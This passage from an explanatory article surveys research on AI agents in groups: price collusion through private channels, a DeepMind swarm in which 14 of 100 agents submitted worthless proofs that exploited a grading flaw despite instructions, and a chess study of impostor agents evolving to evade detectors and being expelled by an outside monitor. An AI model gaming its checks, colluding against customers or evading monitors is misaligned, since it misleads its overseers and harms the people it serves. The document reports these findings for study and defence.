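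Similarity between agents doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all worse off. In a pricing game, three to eight agents selling the same product began to collude almost at once when they had a private channel. Without one, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Acting alike helped the agents in this game, at their customers' expense.

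Sharing a model can also weaken a group's defence against a cheater. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, others running on the same model will probably make it too. A liar who fools one agent will therefore probably fool the others, so their agreement is weak evidence that the liar is honest.

However, an agent can't safely assume that a copy of itself will draw the same conclusion from the same message. Le Mercier and colleagues showed some of their chess teams a report that correctly gave every member close to a 0% chance of being the impostor. The agents had the same model and instructions, but they interpreted the report in five different ways. They understood it as intended in 28% of cases and took it as proof that their teammates were competent in 29%. Others thought it rated the moves, or that a score of zero identified the impostor. Some agents that had also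 received the warning decided that they must be the impostor, since nobody else was suspicious.

### Cheating in a swarm of mathematicians

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a case study of a much larger group of agents, some of which cheated while others tried to stop them. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to study how agents collaborate. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The agents could use a public message board, private messages and a library that automatically displayed every proof the grading program accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt to get around the checks would be rejected.

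The swarm solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a weakness in the grading program that made it accept worthless proofs. The agent submitted some, and they appeared in the library, where other agents studied them and learned the method. Within 27 minutes, the grading program had accepted worthless proofs for the other 34 problems.

Clark, in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, gives the researchers' breakdown of the 100 agents.

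| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the prohibition and used the weakness |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it too |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the weakness, 24 (63%) refused to use it and objected. The main gap was awareness, since the cheats spread so quickly that most of the swarm never found out why the problems were disappearing.

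The whistleblowers detected the cheating by examining the work, without needing to predict how any particular partner would behave. An agent called prover-beta went through the library, realised that the accepted files contained no real mathematics, and told three others. Prover-rho built its own test file to confirm that the weakness was real, then declined to use it. Prover-phi noticed that the supposed proofs were mathematically absurd. The set included conjectures nobody had ever proved, which may have helped by making a sudden run of successes suspicious. A proof is much easier to check than an impostor's opinion about a chess move, because all the evidence is in the file.

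The converts also saw other agents' cheating proofs enter the library without penalty, and one decided that the threat in its instructions was probably a bluff. The rules encouraged cheating too, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted an accepted proof first. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to an agent that cheated. Some agents gave up on honest work after this happened to them repeatedly.

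### Why the reports had no effect

Whistleblowers warned others in private and in public, filed reports, suggested fixes to the grading program, and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Prover-beta announced a boycott and stopped proving theorems until somebody restored order.

None of this stopped the cheating. As Clark explains, the agents sent their complaints through a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and the researchers read them afterwards. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

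The boycott couldn't have worked either. Withholding cooperation hurts a cheater that depends on it, but these cheaters needed nothing from the honest agents. Every agent that stopped working left more problems for the cheaters to claim. A public warning could also have done harm by telling an undecided agent that the weakness existed.

The researchers concluded that fixing each weakness in a grading program would be an endless contest in which cheaters have the advantage. They recommend giving agents ways to resolve disputes and impose graduated penalties. They also argue against cutting off communication, because the library that spread the cheat also allowed honest agents to discover it.

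The counts and timings come from one run with one model, so the exact shares mean little. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but gives no figures for them.

### An outside detector that can expel

In the chess study, Le Mercier and colleagues tested a detector that had the power the whistleblowers lacked. They trained a small language model, separate from the team, to read the discussion and estimate the probability that each agent was the impostor. They tried two ways of using it against the most developed impostors, which were not in its training data.

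In the first, they showed the probabilities to the agents before each vote. This raised the score from −284.5 to +30.5, still well below the +198 of an honest team. It also lowered the honest team's score to +93, partly because agents gave up good ideas. In honest teams that weren't shown the probabilities, agents that favoured the best move against the majority switched to the majority's choice 31% of the time. After reading that none of their teammates looked suspicious, they switched 85% of the time.

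In the second, the detector gave the agents no information and removed any agent whose probability of being the impostor exceeded 50%. The others played on without it. The score rose to +262, roughly the level of an honest team. When the detector's scores went to the agents, it flagged the impostor on only about a third of turns, but one detection is enough to remove an agent. It removed the impostor in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, and removed an honest agent only once in the 20 games.

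These results favour an outside detector, but the comparison wasn't quite equal. In games with expulsion, the same agent was the impostor throughout, whereas in the other games a randomly chosen agent was the impostor on each turn. The agents also couldn't see earlier moves or discussions, so they couldn't build up a record of a partner's behaviour, which almost every method of detecting cheaters in a repeated game relies on. The study therefore shows that agents without memory are poor at policing themselves, but not how well agents with a record would do. Better information might not be enough, because agents who were given the highest suspicion score that each teammate had received so far still did worse than in games with expulsion.

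The 14 main conditions also don't include expulsion in a team with no impostor. The detector rarely suspected anyone in such teams when it only reported its scores, so it would probably have expelled few honest agents.

An outside detector has to keep up with impostors that change their methods. Le Mercier and colleagues measured how well detectors do this using F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and falls as the detector misses impostors or accuses anyone honest. A simple detector based on pairs of neighbouring words scored 0.99 on the first 178 kinds of impostor and 0.02 on the next 62, which had developed to evade it. The small language model scored 0.616 on those 62.

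This model was trained specifically to adapt from few examples. After one adjustment based on 20 labelled messages from a new kind of impostor, its score on that kind rose by 0.193 on average. A conventionally trained version gained only 0.025. Half of the 20 examples have to come from known impostors, so somebody must first catch the new kind of impostor by other means.
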